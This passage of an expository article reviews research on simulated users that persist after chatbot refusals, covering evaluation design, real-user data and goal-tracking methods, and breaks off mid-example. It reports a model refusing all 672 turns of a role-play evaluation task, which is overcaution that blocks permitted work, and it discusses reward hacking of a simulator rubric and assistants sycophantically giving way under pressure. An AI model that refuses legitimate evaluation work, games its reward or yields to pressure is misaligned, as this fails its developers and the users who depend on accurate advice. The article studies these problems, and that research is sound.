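# Training simulated users to persist and to resist redirection realistically

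## What is a persistent simulated user, and why train one?

A user simulator is a program that plays the human side of a conversation with a chatbot. Developers use simulators to test and train assistants because conversations with real people cost money and take time. Early simulators followed hand-written rules, with a goal for the user and an agenda of pending actions that determined the next move (Naous, Laban et al., *Flipping the Dialogue*, 2025). Today the simulator is usually a large language model. A persistent simulated user keeps pursuing the same goal after the assistant refuses a request or steers the conversation elsewhere.

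*SimulatorArena* (2025) sets out the arrangement formally. At turn $t$ the simulator $\pi_u$ draws its next message from a probability distribution,

$$y_u^t \sim \pi_u(\cdot \mid I_u, S_u, H_{t-1}),$$

where $I_u$ is information about the user, $S_u$ is a style of writing and $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far. The assistant replies, the two alternate until the conversation ends, and a rater then scores the transcript or some outcome extracted from it. Persistence has a plain meaning in these terms. When $H_{t-1}$ ends in a refusal, persistence is the probability that the next message still pursues the original goal.

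The rater can be a simple rule. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents in which a program compares the final state of an airline's or a shop's database with the expected one. Where no rule can settle the matter, developers use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score text against written criteria. A judge is cheap and fast, but its scores need checking against human ones. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) did this for a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On a four-point scale, their judge matched the median of three human annotators exactly in 72% of cases and came within one point in 98%. On a separate test set with a single annotator, the figures fell to 63% and 86%. The annotators agreed exactly with each other only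 a little more than half the time, so a judge of this kind is about as reliable as one careful person.

A medical example shows why the later turns matter. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots on WhatsApp, in India, South Africa and Kenya, with simulated users who could send up to ten messages. (The lead authors work for a vendor of user simulation.) The chatbots recognised emergencies correctly at first, but withdrew their advice when the simulated user played the symptom down without adding any clinical information. A user 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less and remarked that babies sleep a lot, and the chatbot agreed that this "can be normal". A test that stopped at the first reply would have recorded a pass. Mittal and colleagues had to write the pushback into their scenarios because simulators are unrealistically cooperative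 by default.

Results from Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that a one-turn test misses most sycophancy failures. Their simulated users sent five messages each, and for every failed conversation the judge quoted the sentence that showed the failure most clearly. Only 6% of the quoted sycophancy failures were in the assistant's first reply, although some of the others may have begun before the quoted sentence. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in an audit of 17 chatbots. The chatbots' first replies to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts were nearly identical, but their replies diverged widely once the user declined outside help.

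### Asking again, declining and staying

People often use "persistence" loosely for three different behaviours: asking again for what the assistant refused, declining what it offered instead, and staying in the conversation. Suppose a customer asks for a refund and the assistant refuses but offers a voucher. If she replies "I want my money back", she is asking again. If she replies "I don't want a voucher", she is declining the offer. If she sends any further message, even a friendly question about opening hours, she is staying in the conversation. She may do any one of these without the others. For example, she can take the voucher and still press for the refund, or turn the voucher down and leave.

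Tests do not always measure declining a new subject separately from repeating the original request. In a test by Naous and colleagues, the user asks a question, such as who sang a certain song, and the assistant says it is unsure and proposes another subject. The simulator passes if it refuses the suggestion and holds to its original question, so one score covers both. They separately measure whether the simulator ends the conversation where the real user did. *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing recommender chatbots, includes a simulator that uses one prompt to decide whether the user continues and another to write the message if so. A designer can therefore adjust how willing the user is to continue without changing how stubbornly the user holds to a request.

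The separation matters because a simulator can ask again and decline too rarely, yet still be too patient. GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant model prompted to act as a user, held to its question in 71% of the diversion tests that Naous and colleagues ran. Yet it hardly ever recognised the end of a conversation. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and premature endings, was 1.4 out of 100, and none of the four prompted models scored above 15.3. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) reports that simulated customers of a sales agent were also too patient. A simulator with both faults accepts the voucher, thanks the assistant and keeps chatting. The transcript is long but contains almost no pressure, so the number of turns is a poor measure of how hard a test was.

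### How a model learns its role

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a model to reproduce example texts. Each example pairs a context with the message that followed it, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make that message more probable. SFT minimises the sum of $-\log \pi_\theta(u \mid c)$ over all examples, where $c$ is the context, $u$ the message and $\theta$ the parameters. For an assistant, the target messages are helpful answers. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same objective for simulators, with the conversation and a description of the user as context and the user's real next message as the target. The model learns whatever habits the examples contain, including how often people repeat a request.

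In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own outputs, a rule or a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so RL needs no example of the right message. In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used RL after SFT to produce simulated users that bargain and resist manipulation. They added this stage because SFT ties a model to the range of its examples, whereas an open conversation usually allows many good replies. Part of their score checks format, and the rest comes from a rubric that covers consistency with the user's profile, quality of reasoning, agreement between the reasoning and the reply, and strategic skill.

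Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. It is a constant risk in RL because training optimizes only the score. For instance, the rubric in *UserLM-R1* rewards seizing the initiative through "logical counterattacks". A real customer who notices a sales trick might say "no thanks" and hang up. A simulator trained on that rubric could score higher by arguing instead, which would make it less like a real customer.

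### Why assistant models make compliant users

Most simulators are prompted simulators, meaning assistant models instructed to act as a user. SFT and RL have already trained them to be helpful and to move a conversation forward, so they tend to accept an alternative when the reply is "I can't do that, but how about this?" Naous and colleagues describe the user as "the pilot of the conversation", who needs to be somewhat stubborn about the goal, while the assistant needs to be flexible. They suspect that prompted models accept diversions out of sycophancy. Chen attributes both the accepted diversions and the excessive patience to instruction tuning, which rewards an engaged and helpful partner and uses data with little of the stalling, deflecting and disappearing that real people do.

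Several observations fit these hypotheses about the cause. In another test by Naous and colleagues, the simulator asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it did not know and asked for the answer. The prompted models dropped the user's role and answered their own question in roughly 20 to 60% of cases. General ability did not help, as GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini both at keeping the role and at keeping to the goal (71% versus 89%). UserLM-8b, a small model trained on real users' messages, kept to the goal in 95% of cases.

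Zhou and colleagues gave 451 people and 31 simulators the same 165 customer-service tasks. When the agent made a mistake, people pushed back, while the simulators tended to change course quietly. On an index of similarity to the human participants, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, compared with 92.7 when one group of people was measured against another. Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode" that inflates the agents' success rates. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) attributes sycophancy and gradual drift away from the assigned character to the use of assistant models as users.

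Assistant training can also stop a simulation altogether. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a persuasion exercise in which Claude Opus 5, assigned to simulate the person being persuaded, refused on all 672 turns. The software replaced each refusal with a fixed sentence and gave a score of zero, so every tested assistant appeared to have failed. Claude Sonnet 5 played the part when given the same input.

Compliant simulated users also cause problems when developers use them to train assistants. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), such training has consistently relied on language models role-playing as users. If these simulated users drop every request the assistant refuses, the assistant gets no practice in maintaining a refusal when a user persists.

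### One request against six

An invented example shows how much an assistant's measured safety depends on the user. Assistant A gives in to each request with probability 0.10, independently of earlier requests, so the chance that it gives in at least once in $n$ requests is $1 - 0.9^n$. Assistant B gives in to the first request with probability 0.15 and, if it refuses that one, refuses all later ones.

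| Requests per conversation | Assistant A fails | Assistant B fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% |
| 6 | 47% | 15% |
| 20 | 88% | 15% |

Assistant A looks safer than assistant B when the simulated user asks once, but three times as dangerous when the user asks six times, even though neither assistant has changed.

Suppose that 80% of real users ask once and leave, and the other 20% ask six times. A then fails in about 17% of real conversations ($0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 47\%$). A simulator that gives up immediately gives an estimate of 10%, and one that always asks six times gives 47%, so both too little and too much persistence are misleading, and here too much produces the larger error. The six-request test is still useful for checking whether a determined person could break the assistant, provided that nobody reads 47% as the failure rate among ordinary users.

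Real assistants' failures are unlikely to be as independent from turn to turn as A's. If they were, first failures would become slightly rarer with each turn, because fewer conversations would remain without a failure. In the data of Pulipaka and colleagues, the share of quoted failures rises from 6% in the first reply to 31% in the fifth. Part of this rise comes from the judge quoting the clearest sentence, and part from simulated users following a plan to increase pressure. Sycophancy occurred in 49% of conversations in scenarios labelled for repeated pressing, and in 47% where the user was supposed to accept correction. These similar rates don't show that persistence hardly matters, because the user sent five messages in both kinds of scenario, giving the assistant the same number of chances to fail.

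The content of those messages can matter too. Pulipaka and colleagues retested one assistant with a stronger model as the simulator. The assistant's sycophancy rate stayed at 42%, but its rate of empathy failures rose from 17% to 42% because the stronger simulator kept returning to hurt feelings and pressed for flat verdicts on other people. They conclude that tests with their default simulator probably underestimate such failures. They may be right, but the comparison included no human users, so it cannot show which simulator behaved more like them.

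Some designers therefore also set an upper limit on persistence. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses an LLM judge to reject simulated users who stop seeking the assigned goal, repeat a request excessively, or block progress after reasonable clarification. Excessive repetition is hard to judge because people often repeat themselves even when nobody has refused them anything. In the human conversations that *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) used for reference, a third of users' turns only repeated information already given.

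### Four ways to make a simulated user persist

A hidden goal is one that the simulator has and the tested assistant cannot see. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) gives its simulator a hidden goal and instructions to persist and to change tactics after a deflection. A refusal budget sets how many refusals the simulated user will meet, or how many redirections it will decline, before it gives way or leaves. Fine-tuning on real users' messages trains the simulator to write what people wrote at the same point in recorded conversations. Reinforcement learning scores the simulator's own messages and makes the persistent ones more likely, but this works only as well as the score distinguishes a determined person from a merely argumentative one.

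## What do real people do after a refusal or a redirection?

A persistent simulator is realistic only if it shows each reaction to a refusal about as often as the people it simulates do. Those people react in at least eight ways. Suppose again that a customer asks a shop's chatbot for a refund, and the chatbot refuses and offers a voucher.

| Response | What the customer does | Trace in the log of that chat |
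|---|---|---|
| Leaving | Closes the window | None |
| Rewording | Asks for the same refund in other words | A message with the same goal |
| Narrowing the request | Asks for half the money back | A smaller request |
| Explaining herself | Mentions that the kettle arrived broken | A reason, with or without a new request |
| Arguing | Disputes the shop's returns policy | An objection |
| Insulting | Calls the chatbot useless | An insult, sometimes as the last message |
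| Accepting the alternative | Takes the voucher | Agreement, or nothing if she acts elsewhere |
| Returning later | Opens a new chat the next day | None in the old chat |

Rewording or narrowing a request is a form of persistence. Explaining and arguing are too, if the customer still wants the refund. An insult may accompany another attempt or end the conversation. People also combine these responses, for example by complaining, giving a reason and asking again in a single message.

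### How often people leave or ask again

*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) measures whether a refusal makes people less likely to write another message, using LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two large public collections of real chatbot conversations. Simply comparing refused and answered users exaggerates the effect, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply. Users of one model, Koala-13b, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked.

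The adjustment relies on the randomness of language models. Given nearly identical prompts, the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, so chance partly decides which users meet a refusal. Kireyev estimates

$$\tau = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 1],$$

where $T = 1$ means that the assistant's first reply was a refusal. $Y(1)$ is 1 if the user would write again after a refusal and 0 if not, and $Y(0)$ is the same for an answer. The result $\tau$ is the change that refusals caused in the chance of another message, among the conversations that actually met one.

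The study covers 15 models and risky prompts in English. It gives precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. For the same version of GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points in ordinary traffic but 2.9 in a sample chosen for risky prompts. Even for a single assistant, how often simulated users should leave after a refusal depends on which users they are meant to represent.

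These estimates assume that no hidden factor influences both the refusal and the user's decision to leave. In six of the 13 cases, such a factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the estimate. A weaker factor could overturn the other seven.

Kireyev also had a language model classify what people wrote after refusals. Among GPT-3.5-turbo users in the sample chosen for risky prompts, 78% of written replies retried the refused request or escalated it. About 17% used tactics typical of attempts to get round an assistant's safeguards, compared with 5% of replies after an answer. These users were probably more determined than most. Many of the conversations came from the same people, and this was the only group in which refusals seemed to make another message more likely, by 8 percentage points. The increase fell to 2 points when Kireyev compared only conversations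 from different users, and neither increase is statistically distinguishable from zero. The 78% also combines retrying with escalation, so a designer cannot use it to decide how often a simulated user should reword, narrow or argue.

### Students who reworded and students who left

*How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on the full chat histories donated by 36 undergraduates at a public university in the United States, which follow each student across many conversations. The histories contain 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. ChatGPT stated a limitation in about 7% of annotated turns (32% of the turns labelled as its "response behaviour", which made up 22% of all annotated turns). The examples concern things it could not do, such as browsing the web, rather than refusals on safety grounds. People may well react differently when an assistant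 implies that the request itself was wrong.

One student asked ChatGPT to answer a job-interview question in its own voice, and it replied that it had no personal qualifications or experience. The student reworded the question and got a usable outline, then a sample answer, so the refusal added two turns. Another student wanted to compare two pages from a colouring book, which ChatGPT could not see, and typed a one-word insult and left. These cases show that both reactions occur, but one case of each is not enough to tell how common they are.

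Ammari and colleagues also looked for statistical evidence of the two reactions. Students who saw ChatGPT state its limitations more often in one week tended to send fewer messages the next. Yet in a second model, students who saw more of these statements tended to have a longer span between their first and last messages. Ammari and colleagues attribute the conflict to the split between students who reworded and stayed and students who gave up. Their explanation is plausible, but the second model fits 23 predictors to only 36 students. It also links longer use to code writing, job applications and inconsistent answers, so students who used ChatGPT for longer may just have had more of every kind of exchange, including those where it stated its limitations.

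One session of 141 turns shows how persistence can depend on what has worked before. The student kept insisting on a wrong answer, and ChatGPT reversed itself three times before settling on the student's choice. About a hundred turns later the student, who now had reason to think that insistence worked, repeated a claim about another question three times, but ChatGPT held its position. A simulator whose stubbornness is fixed at the start of the conversation would not reproduce this kind of learning.

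Long conversations are not a sign of satisfaction either. In the pilot study of *MonitrLLM* (2026), a system that collects people's reports on their own chatbot use, 61.5% of conversations included at least one follow-up prompt. Participants reported a failure in 30% of these conversations, compared with 12% of those that ended after one exchange. Many follow-ups were presumably attempts to repair a bad answer, but one participant sent 16 and still rated the conversation four out of five.

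### Offers of outside help in a crisis

When a chatbot responds to distress by recommending a helpline, it is offering the person help elsewhere as well as refusing, and the person has to decide whether to accept. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 adults in the United States who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had consistently recommended one. One respondent, frustrated that the chatbot mostly repeated this advice, went to sleep without calling.

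Respondents did accept other suggestions. After the conversation, 22% used a coping technique that the chatbot had proposed, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to someone they knew. Another 16% went to sleep. A simulated user who declines every suggestion would therefore be as unrealistic as one who accepts them all. However, these figures describe what people did after a whole conversation, not how they replied to a particular redirection.

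Ajmani and colleagues did not ask for transcripts, to protect respondents' privacy. Their survey supports the premise of the audit by Nepal and colleagues, in which simulated users declined outside help, but it cannot show what a real person would have typed at that point. The sample leans towards people who like chatbots, since 79% were satisfied with the conversation they described. More than half had never tried a helpline.

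*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the reasons people decline a redirection. The study surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support, 13 of whom had met a refusal, and interviewed six users in depth. One woman avoided a crisis line because she feared it would track her location or police would turn up at her door. She also found advice to take a walk insensitive to people with disabilities. A man who was told to see a doctor felt patronised because he already knew he could. Each objection came from the person's own circumstances, which a simulator instructed only to "resist" would not have.

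Another interviewee became angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject and told him to seek help. He later decided that the advice had been right and wished he had listened sooner, and he felt lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Someone reading only the log of that evening would conclude that he had rejected the redirection. Six interviews are too few to show how common such a change of mind is, but they show that a person's reply in the chat can differ from what they eventually decide.

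### Does the style of the refusal matter?

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran an experiment in which 480 people made 3,840 ratings of replies to potentially harmful requests. Each participant read a request together with an assigned motive, harmless or malicious, and then saw a reply that the researchers had generated in advance. The reply took one of five forms:

- a flat refusal
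- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection to related, safer information
- partial help, meaning general information without usable details
- a full answer

Participants rated the replies on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration. They liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was malicious, and flat refusals least. Partial help lowered the positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did, and explanations and redirections fell in between. Overall, the assigned motive mattered very little compared with whether the reply matched what the participant expected.

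Ratings of this kind don't measure what people would do next. In Kireyev's logs for one version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals lowered the chance of another message by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. This is consistent with the ratings but only suggestive, because a long refusal is not necessarily a well-explained one, and Kireyev ran the comparison only to check that both kinds had an effect.

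Partial help raises a separate problem for simulation. In the definition Zheng and colleagues use, it contains no explicit refusal, so a real person may not notice that the assistant has held anything back and would then ask an ordinary follow-up question. A simulated user whose instructions label every such reply as a refusal is likely to object too often.

Reactions may also change as refusals accumulate. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 participants a series of 18 exchanges with no refusals, a few or many. Refusals came either with a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, or without one. Giving a reason raised satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. Participants preferred a false answer to a refusal, although they rated false answers as less accurate than true ones. The study measured satisfaction,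 not whether people would have reworded their question or left, but its results suggest that a simulator may need to treat the tenth refusal differently from the first.

### Why the records mislead

People who leave write nothing, so a collection of replies contains only those who stayed. Let $w$ be the probability that a refused user writes again in the same chat, and $a$ the share of those written replies that ask again. Then $w \times a$ is the share of all refused users who ask again in that chat. If $a$ is 78%, as in the group of GPT-3.5-turbo users, this share is 31% when $w$ is 0.4 and 62% when $w$ is 0.8. A simulator that learns only from written replies behaves as if $w$ were 1. Kireyev's main estimates give the amount by which refusals reduce $w$, but not $w$ itself.

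Silence is also ambiguous. The customer who closes the window may have given up, accepted the voucher on another page or phoned the shop. She may also open a new chat the next day and ask again, in which case an analyst working one conversation at a time counts her as two people, one of whom gave up. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers to link the two chats. For WildChat, Kireyev groups conversations by a scrambled internet address, which can change between visits or belong to several people. The students' donated histories do link chats, but they stop on the day of the donation, so a student who carried on afterwards looks like one who quit.

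Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot by Li and colleagues (2020), in which about 45% of users who abandoned it long-term did so after a single failure to make progress, and 90% did so after three or fewer. These percentages suggest that many users who leave for good do so early. They don't give the chance of leaving after one failure, because they exclude everyone who met a failure and stayed.

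Another problem is that people in the records may not want what they ask for. Kireyev warns that LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat attract enthusiasts and testers, and some of them may send a risky request only to see what the model does. Recruited participants do not want what they ask for either. Zheng and colleagues assigned them motives, such as collecting jokes for a book, but a participant with that motive loses nothing when the assistant refuses, and the researchers could not confirm that participants stayed in role. Respondents in the crisis survey had wanted help badly, but they were describing the experience from memory.

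The assistants that refuse most often can provide the least usable evidence. Kireyev had to exclude Llama-2-13b-chat from the main results because it refused 68% of risky prompts, leaving too few answered prompts for comparison. Yet a developer would particularly want a realistic persistent user for an assistant that refuses often.

None of these studies reports the shares of all eight responses among ordinary users. Until a study does, any claim that a simulator persists realistically can rest only on a comparison with part of what people do.

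## How do hidden goals keep a simulated user on course?

A simulator gets its hidden goal in a private brief, which also sets out what the user knows and when to reveal it. The brief has to stay private. If the assistant knew that a customer would never accept a voucher, for example, it would have no reason to offer one. And if the customer revealed the whole brief in her first message, the assistant wouldn't have to ask for details, so the test wouldn't cover that step.

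In *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025) instruct their simulator to reveal information gradually, as a real person would, and to say it doesn't know when the assistant asks for something that isn't in the brief. The briefs in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (Teja, Talur and colleagues, 2026) are about 930 words long and forbid the simulated traveller from asking for more than one option at a time.

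### From agendas to prompts

Simulated users had hidden goals before they were built on language models. In the agenda-based simulators of the 2000s, such as that of Schatzmann and colleagues (2007), the agenda was a stack of pending user acts, such as "state the price range" or "ask for the phone number". The simulator took its next act from the top of the stack, and when the system asked a question, it put the answer on top. The simulator could not lose its goal, because each act stayed on the stack until a rule removed it. However, the acts were codes rather than natural sentences.

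A prompted simulator has no stack to track its goals, so before each message it has to work out again what it has asked for, what the assistant has refused, and what remains.

### How the goal gets lost

Mehri and colleagues read about 50 conversations between small prompted simulators and customer-service assistants and sorted the failures they found. In a third of the failures, the simulator forgot or mixed up parts of its goal, such as returning two items instead of returning one and exchanging the other. In 23% it contradicted its brief, for example by inventing credit card details the user did not have. In 21% the conversation ended too early or never ended, and in 12% the simulator ran out of turns. In the remaining 11% it gave one part of the goal too much weight. Some of these simulators kept asking for something they could not get and never reached the rest of the goal, so a simulator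 can also lose its goal by persisting too much.

Teja and colleagues measured the problem in longer tasks. Each of their 500 workflows is a trip with several bookings in a fixed order, and each booking has a list of options to try one by one. A script determines which attempts fail, so that a complete trip takes 11 to 38 requests. The simulator succeeds only if it makes every request in the right order with the right details and then stops. In one example, the simulator was told to ask for a hotel on Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday. When Monday failed, it skipped to Friday, so the assistant was never tested on the prescribed retries.

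Teja and colleagues then used the same simulator throughout (Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model) and changed only the wording of the assistant's replies. The first column of figures below shows the share of workflows the simulator completed correctly when it had only its goal. The second shows the share when it also kept a written record of its progress.

| The assistant's reply | Goal only | Goal and record |
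|---|---|---|
| Names the booking that succeeded or failed | 62.8% | 96.0% |
| Reports only success or failure | 72.6% | 93.2% |
| Lists every option tried so far | 82.0% | 90.6% |
| Restates the attempt and, after a failure, suggests alternatives | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| Restates the attempt | 92.8% | 94.2% |

Teja and colleagues explain the jump from 62.8% to 92.8% by saying that the simulator doesn't have to keep track itself when the assistant repeats what it has just tried. This is probably most of the explanation but not all of it. If memory were the only factor, an assistant that listed every earlier attempt should have helped at least as much, but it helped less.

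This result affects comparisons of assistants, because two assistants tested with the same simulator may not face the same pressure. The simulated user may stop pursuing its goal sooner with an assistant that replies "I can't do that" than with one that replies "I can't refund the kettle", and the assistant with the vaguer reply would then look safer than it is. Teja and colleagues studied failed bookings, so the size of this effect after a real refusal is unknown.

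The suggested alternatives in the fourth row are a kind of redirection, but with them the simulator completed only 14 fewer workflows out of 500 than when the assistant restated the attempt and suggested nothing. Prompted simulators accepted diversions far more often in the tests by Naous and colleagues, but they had only a question to work from, while this simulator had an explicit list of what to try next.

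To produce the second column, Teja and colleagues had the simulator write a private note before each message, recording the current task, the outcome of the last attempt, the options already tried, those remaining and the next action. They also tested simpler aids with the assistant that reported only success or failure. Repeating the whole goal at every turn made results worse (64.2%), while a free-text summary helped somewhat (80.0%). A list of tried and remaining options without the outcome of the last attempt was much worse still (35.0%). In half of those runs the simulator booked its taxi and then kept asking for the other car models, apparently because the list didn't show that the booking had succeeded.

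The full note lowered the success rate of the smallest model, which has 32 billion parameters, from 25.2% to 16.8%. Teja and colleagues also point out that the measure rewards following a script, whereas real travellers go back and change their minds.

### Tracking the goal turn by turn

Mehri and colleagues had earlier proposed a more general record, which they call user goal state tracking. A language model first splits the brief into components of five kinds. A second model then updates the status of each component after every exchange. The examples in this table are invented.

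| Component | Example | Status at the start | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | She bought the kettle 45 days ago | Aligned | Misaligned for good if she contradicts it |
| Policy | She writes short messages | Aligned | Misaligned for good if she breaks it |
| Task objective | Get a refund | Incomplete | Attempted, then complete |
| Requirement | The money goes back to her card | Incomplete | Attempted, then complete |
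| Preference | She would like it this week | Misaligned | Aligned once she mentions it |

"Attempted" means the user has tried enough but cannot proceed for reasons outside her control, such as a limitation of the assistant. It counts as a success in the final score so that the simulator does not lose points for the assistant's failures.

The method then has three stages. In the first, the simulator receives the latest goal state before it writes each message. Its message at turn $i$ is then

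$$u_i = U(C_{i-1}, S_{i-1}),$$

where $C_{i-1}$ is the conversation so far and $S_{i-1}$ the set of statuses after the previous exchange.

The external tracker requires many extra model calls, so the second stage trains smaller models to keep track of their goals without it. A large model with access to the goal state produced 1,000 conversations. Before each message, it wrote out its reasoning about what it had achieved, what remained and how to stay in character. Mehri and colleagues then used SFT to train models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to reproduce both the reasoning and the messages.

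The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes eight candidate outputs for the same point in a conversation, and each earns half a point for every kind of component it satisfies.

The gains were uneven. The table gives the success rate of the smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, averaged over the five kinds of component. MultiWOZ Challenge is a set of difficult travel-booking goals that Mehri and colleagues built, and the other two sets come from τ-bench.

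| Test | Prompt only | Goal state shown | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ Challenge | 61.3% | 63.7% | 72.3% | 75.4% |
| τ-bench, airline | 82.7% | 84.1% | 89.7% | 91.5% |
| τ-bench, retail | 82.0% | 81.4% | 79.7% | 83.2% |

The model improved by 14 points on the first test but by only one on the retail tasks, even though the training data included retail goals and no airline ones. The averages also combine components that changed by very different amounts. On MultiWOZ Challenge, success on task objectives rose from 78% to 98%, while success on policies, the rules about how the simulated user should behave, rose only from 18% to 34%. Success on profiles fell from 55% to 52%.

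These figures are also somewhat circular, because the RL stage rewards the same kind of status that the evaluation counts. Human annotators agreed with the automatic statuses in 86% of cases overall but only 73% for policies. The evidence is therefore weakest on how the user behaves, which matters most for realistic resistance.

### Putting the agenda back

*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with the old stack. A model first converts the brief into a user profile and a set of tasks, each with optional conditional rules. In one example, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one that is clicky, full-size and backlit. If the assistant reports that no such keyboard exists, she accepts one without a backlight under a conditional rule. The rule sets in advance how much of her request she will give up, and when.

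Each of the simulator's turns then has two steps. In the first, the model updates the stack with one or more of four operations:

- PUSH adds a new item on top, such as a question from the assistant that the user must answer first.
- POP removes the top item once the user has dealt with it.
- MODIFY changes an item when the assistant's message triggers a conditional rule.
- WAIT leaves the stack as it is.

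In the second step, the model writes a message that fits the top item. It can see the items below but should not pursue them yet. Mehri and colleagues have a model judge the status of every component in the brief after each exchange, whereas ARGUS changes only the items that an operation touches. When an operation removes the assistant's question, the refund becomes the top item again.

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues compared the two approaches using their own score, which combines faithfulness to the brief, obedience to its rules, progress towards the goal and correct format. On retail tasks with their largest model, ARGUS scored 91.3 out of 100, a plain prompt 73.1 and goal state tracking 63.1. The same model played the simulator and the assistant and judged the transcripts, though the researchers checked its judgments against their own ratings and another model's. On MultiWOZ tasks, ARGUS's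 advantage mostly disappeared, and a plain prompt did slightly better with three of the six models.

One category of error in this study, especially relevant to redirection, covers simulators that accepted an option their brief ruled out or revealed information too early. In retail conversations, the rate of these errors was 22% for ARGUS and between 39% and 47% for the other five methods. An explicit agenda roughly halved the rate, but a simulated customer meant to refuse a voucher would still be far from reliable.

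These errors can make the tested assistant look better than it is. In retail conversations where the assistant completed its task, the simulator broke at least one rule 48 to 61% of the time with the other methods and 34% of the time with ARGUS. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues found that many of these successes came from shortcuts, such as a simulated user who compromised unconditionally as soon as the assistant struggled. ARGUS also assumes, as they warn, that the user's goal consists of distinct tasks, which isn't true of someone who wants to talk about a bad week.

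### Making the assistant earn the information

For a conversation of that kind, the important question is what the user is willing to reveal. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, address it for chatbots that offer emotional company. Their simulator has an inventory of things the user might say, from plain facts to deep vulnerabilities, and a gate that controls how deep it may go. The gate has five states:

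| State | What the chatbot must have done | Deepest material allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Nothing | Facts |
| Asked or natural | Asked a relevant open question, or let the topic continue naturally | Facts |
| Felt heard | Reflected or named the feeling accurately, without judging it or overriding it with advice | Feelings |
| Felt safe | Kept this up for at least two exchanges in a row | Feelings |
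| Earned deep trust | Also responded to a disclosed feeling without avoiding it or lecturing | Deep vulnerability |

At each turn, a model classifies the chatbot's reply as one of eight kinds of behaviour, and fixed rules determine how the gate moves. Good replies raise it, but never past a state the chatbot has not yet earned. If the chatbot judges, lectures or mentions something on the user's list of sore points, the gate falls by one state and the user becomes guarded about the subject. Rushed advice does not move the gate but ends the run of good exchanges. A hasty referral to a helpline would presumably count as rushed advice. Even when the gate is open, the user may choose to say nothing.

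One odd consequence of the rules is that a bland reply sends the gate from its highest state down to the second, while a lecture lowers it by only one state. The lecture does leave the user guarded, but a real person might not forgive it more readily than a dull answer.

Liu and colleagues trained this behaviour into models by SFT on a mixture of real conversations from a companion service and synthetic ones that followed the gate's rules. To see which data mattered, they compared three Chinese-language models of the same size. Each model played 100 users twice, once with a good chatbot and once with one that touched sore points. For each user, they scored each conversation 1 if the simulator went beyond plain facts and 0 if it did not, then subtracted the second score from the first. The average difference was 0.61 for the model trained only on synthetic conversations, 0.52 for the mixture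 and 0.08 for the model trained only on real ones, so the behaviour almost disappeared without the synthetic data. The three models trained for different numbers of steps, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

One possible reason is that the real conversations contained few examples of how people respond when the chatbot behaves well. Raters judged the chatbot's behaviour to be good in only 2.3% of them, and few users had both a good and a bad conversation.

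Another possibility is that real people don't follow the ladder closely. In a sample of 999 real conversations, deep material appeared more often after the gate would have opened, but the gate did not reliably predict how deep a person eventually went. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the gate as a specification rather than a model of human disclosure. When five members of the project team had to pick the real person's next message from a pair, they chose the simulator's 38% of the time. Perfect imitation would give 50%.

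### A refund after the deadline

In this invented conversation, a customer wants her money back for a kettle she bought 45 days ago, but the shop only allows returns for 30 days. Under her brief, she can't accept a voucher, and she has two private facts to reveal: the kettle began to leak in its second week, and she emailed the shop on day 28 but got no answer. She should mention the leak after the first refusal and the email after the second. The assistant can't see the brief or the middle column.

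| The assistant's message | Hidden state after it | The customer's reply |
|---|---|---|
| "How can I help?" | Refund: not yet requested. Held back: leak, email | "I'd like to return a kettle and get my money back." |
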